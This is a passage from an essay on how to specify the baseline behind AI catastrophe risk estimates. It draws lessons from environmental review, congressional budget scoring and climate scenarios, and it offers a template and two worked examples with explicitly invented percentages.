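The White House's Council on Environmental Quality nonetheless gave "no action" two meanings in its guidance on environmental reviews (CEQ 1981), which the government has since withdrawn. For a plan to manage public land, it meant continuing the present management. For a proposed project, such as a dam, it meant not building the project. The Council also considered a version with no land management at all and called it a "useless academic exercise". An AI estimator considering a zero baseline should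 ask whether anyone faces the choice that baseline describes.

The rule to take from regulation is to name the action that is missing and forecast everything else.

### Budgets: current law or current policy

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that Congress passed in 2025, extended tax cuts from 2017 that were due to expire at the end of the year. To estimate the bill's cost, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had to compare it with a world in which Congress didn't pass it. Taxes in that world would be higher under a "current law" baseline, in which the cuts lapse, than under a "current policy" baseline, in which they continue.

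CBO estimated the cost both ways. Its *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, covers the tax section of the Senate's version. The section would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits between 2025 and 2034 against CBO's own baseline, which has to follow assumptions set by two budget laws. It would reduce them by $0.3 trillion against a baseline that the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee had adjusted for current tax policy. For the law as Congress passed it, the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* reports an increase of $3.4 trillion on the current-law baseline and a reduction of $366 billion on the current-policy one.

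The two scores differ by about $3.8 trillion, although they describe the same taxes and spending. Under the procedure that let the Senate pass the bill by a simple majority, the tax section could not add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over the decade or add to them after 2034. Merkley had asked whether it would do either. On CBO's baseline the section broke both limits, and on the chairman's it broke neither.

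A current-policy baseline lets a government pass a temporary measure at a low price and later make it permanent at no apparent cost, though it can sound more realistic because politicians often extend tax cuts. The 2025 law also has temporary provisions, and making ten of them permanent would increase deficits by another $858 billion, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*.

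Some safety effort is also due to expire. A baseline can assume that Redwood Research's two-year grant from Coefficient lapses, as in a current-law score, or that Coefficient renews it, as in a current-policy score. The budget dispute suggests a second rule, which is to state whether the baseline assumes that expiring arrangements will end, and to publish both figures if that assumption changes the estimate much.

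### Climate: a worst case under an ordinary name

For years, many climate papers used "business as usual" to mean RCP8.5, the highest of the standard emissions scenarios. It assumed little or no effort to cut emissions and, according to Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, a 500% increase in coal burning by 2100. In their *Nature* comment *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged people to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome.

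The climate scientist Michael Mann objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), noting that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid cuts had already taken much of its material from an earlier article by Hausfather, which put expected warming at about 3°C instead of the usual 3°C to 5°C. On RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the term "business as usual", as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already suggested, but didn't find the change very substantive.

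Schmidt's reply is reasonable for climate science, because RCP8.5 is also a published set of numbers. A researcher who dislikes the name can look up how much carbon dioxide the scenario assumes for each year. Most AI estimates have no comparable numbers behind the phrase that names their baseline, so when the phrase is wrong or vague, the reader has nothing to check it against.

The scientists who design climate scenarios have retired RCP8.5 and its successor because they judged such high emissions implausible, partly given trends in the cost of renewable energy (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*). President Trump announced that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong. King (2026), in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, concludes instead that action to cut emissions is making a difference. If a scenario assumes no effort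 and people then make an effort, the fact that it didn't come true doesn't show that it was mistaken. But readers who had met RCP8.5 as "business as usual" had some excuse for taking it as a forecast.

The same could easily happen to AI estimates. If people do much more safety work and nothing terrible has happened by 2040, someone will quote the no-additional-effort figures of the 2020s as failed predictions.

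Mann's worry matters here too, because a lower baseline can make a danger seem to have gone away. The highest path in the new set of climate scenarios has lower emissions than before, but warming on it could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*. An AI estimator who replaces a frozen baseline with a more realistic one should keep publishing the old figure beside the new. The third rule is to name a baseline after what it contains and to say how likely it is.

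### A template

An estimate that follows these rules has eight parts, in this order:

1. **Catastrophe.** State which outcome counts and what has to cause it. Takeover and extinction need separate figures.
2. **Horizon.** Give the last year the estimate covers. Moving the period covered by one year can change a total noticeably. In the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, the 2025 law costs $4.2 trillion over the ten years to 2034 and $4.7 trillion over the ten years to 2035.
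3. **Cut-off date.** Give an exact day. CBO measured a law of July 2025 against a baseline from January, so its estimate ignored the tariff and immigration measures that the government had taken in between.
4. **Whose effort.** List the organisations or the kinds of post, not people's beliefs.
5. **Level, trend or rule.** Say what stays fixed and in what unit. In an analysis from 2003, OMB Watch, a group that monitored the federal budget, listed four assumptions about the spending that Congress sets each year. It could stay frozen, rise with inflation, rise with the size of the economy, or keep growing at its recent 7.7% a year. At 7.7%, spending more than doubles in ten years, while under a freeze it doesn't grow at all.
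6. **How others respond.** Say whether companies, governments and other funders react to events. White House officials argued that economic growth would offset the cost of the 2025 law. CBO did expect growth to reduce deficits by $280 billion by 2034, but it also expected higher interest rates to add $405 billion, so allowing for the response made the law more expensive.
7. **Conditioned or imposed.** Say which of the two the figure is. People choosing what to do need the imposed figure, and a headline averaged over several levels needs the conditioned ones.
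8. **Companion figures.** Give the risk for at least one lower and one higher level of effort, with the other parts unchanged. Climate modellers do this as a matter of course, using a handful of scenarios to cover a wide range of plausible futures, as Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* describes.

### "10% without additional safety effort", written out twice

Suppose an estimator has published only "10% without additional safety effort". She might have had a frozen baseline in mind. The percentages in the two versions below are invented, except the 40% growth rate, which is the rate at which the safety field's staff grew between 2022 and 2025.

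> *Frozen staff and money.* If the staff and money devoted to AI safety stay at their level of 31 December 2026, the probability that AI systems take permanent control of humanity's future against people's wishes by the end of 2050 is 10%. The freeze covers the safety teams of AI companies and the organisations on the attached list. These groups replace people who leave, and they may change their methods and use better AI tools. Everyone else, including legislators, responds to events as the estimator expects. The 10% applies if someone imposes the freeze, and she thinks the chance of it happening by itself is 5%. With half the staff and money, the probability would be 13%. If both rose fourfold by the end of 2030 and then stayed level, it would be 6%.

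She might instead have been thinking of the rules that exist now and a field that keeps growing.

> *Current law plus trend.* The probability that AI systems take permanent control of humanity's future against people's wishes by the end of 2050 is 10% if no legislature passes or repeals an AI law after 31 December 2026, and if AI safety staff and funding grow by 40% a year until the end of 2030 and then stay level. The staff and funding counted are those of AI companies' safety teams and the organisations on the attached list. Laws already passed take effect on schedule and are enforced. Companies may change their voluntary commitments. The 10% figure is conditional on both conditions being imposed, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that both would hold on their own. If staff and funding stopped growing at the cut-off date, the probability would be 15%. If they grew as described and legislators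 also required tests before a model's release, it would be 7%.

Both versions fit the original five words, but they describe different worlds. The table shows how some possible events would affect each condition.

| Event | Frozen staff and money | Current law plus trend |
|---|---|---|
| Congress requires outside audits in 2028 | Allowed | Breaks the condition |
| New York repeals its RAISE Act | Allowed | Breaks the condition |
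| Safety staff and money grow by 40% in 2027 | Breaks the condition | Assumed |
| Illinois's audits begin in 2028 | Allowed | Assumed |
| A company delays training a model | Allowed | Allowed |

The frozen version suits a donor because its companion figures describe changes in staff and money, which her grants affect. She can see that a fourfold increase would lower the risk by four percentage points, although she would have to calculate her own share separately. The version with current law suits a legislator, who can see that compulsory tests would lower the risk by three points. If they swapped versions, the donor would have no figure for growth above the trend, and the legislator would have a 10% estimate that already includes whatever laws the estimator expects.

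One person could believe both versions. Four years of growth at 40% multiply staff and money by about 3.8. She puts the risk at 10% with that growth and no new laws, and at 6% with that growth and the laws she expects, so the laws lower it by about four percentage points. If staff and money stay frozen, the laws lower it by five points, from 15% to 10%. Her two 10% figures match only because she thinks new laws would help about as much as nearly quadrupling the field. A reader could not work this out from the original phrase.

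Few journalists will print a hundred words of conditions, so the estimator can write a short version that puts two figures in one sentence, such as "10% by 2050 if safety staff and money stay at their 2026 level, 6% if they quadruple." This makes the first figure harder to quote alone.

### Signs that a baseline is still too vague

A condition that looks precise can still be ambiguous. An estimator can test this by listing five events that might happen in the next three years, as in the table above, and asking two colleagues separately which of them would violate the condition. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. If neither can think of any event that would violate it, the figure is probably an all-things-considered estimate, and the estimator should present it as one.

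Some words leave the baseline unclear unless the estimate defines them. "Current", "further" and "additional" need a date. "Effort" needs a unit, such as people, dollars or hours of computing. "Serious" and "massive" need a number, or at least an example of something that would not qualify.

Another sign is that the estimator says her baseline already includes whatever safety measure a critic expects. If she says this about a company fixing a fault, a new law, a new team and a delayed release, her baseline has grown to include everything she expects people to do, but the estimate is still labelled "without additional effort".

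The estimator may also be unable to describe the present. Someone whose estimate holds safety spending at today's level should be able to say roughly what that level is and where the figure comes from. Government analysts often fail to do this for their own baselines, even with written instructions. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that is often critical of regulation, scored the baselines in 72 American regulatory analyses from 2008 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 2.4. Four analyses had an unclear baseline or none, and another fifteen asserted one without analysis or evidence.

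An estimator who has no companion figures may not have settled on a baseline. For example, she might say "10%" but have no idea whether halving the safety effort would raise it to 11% or 30%.
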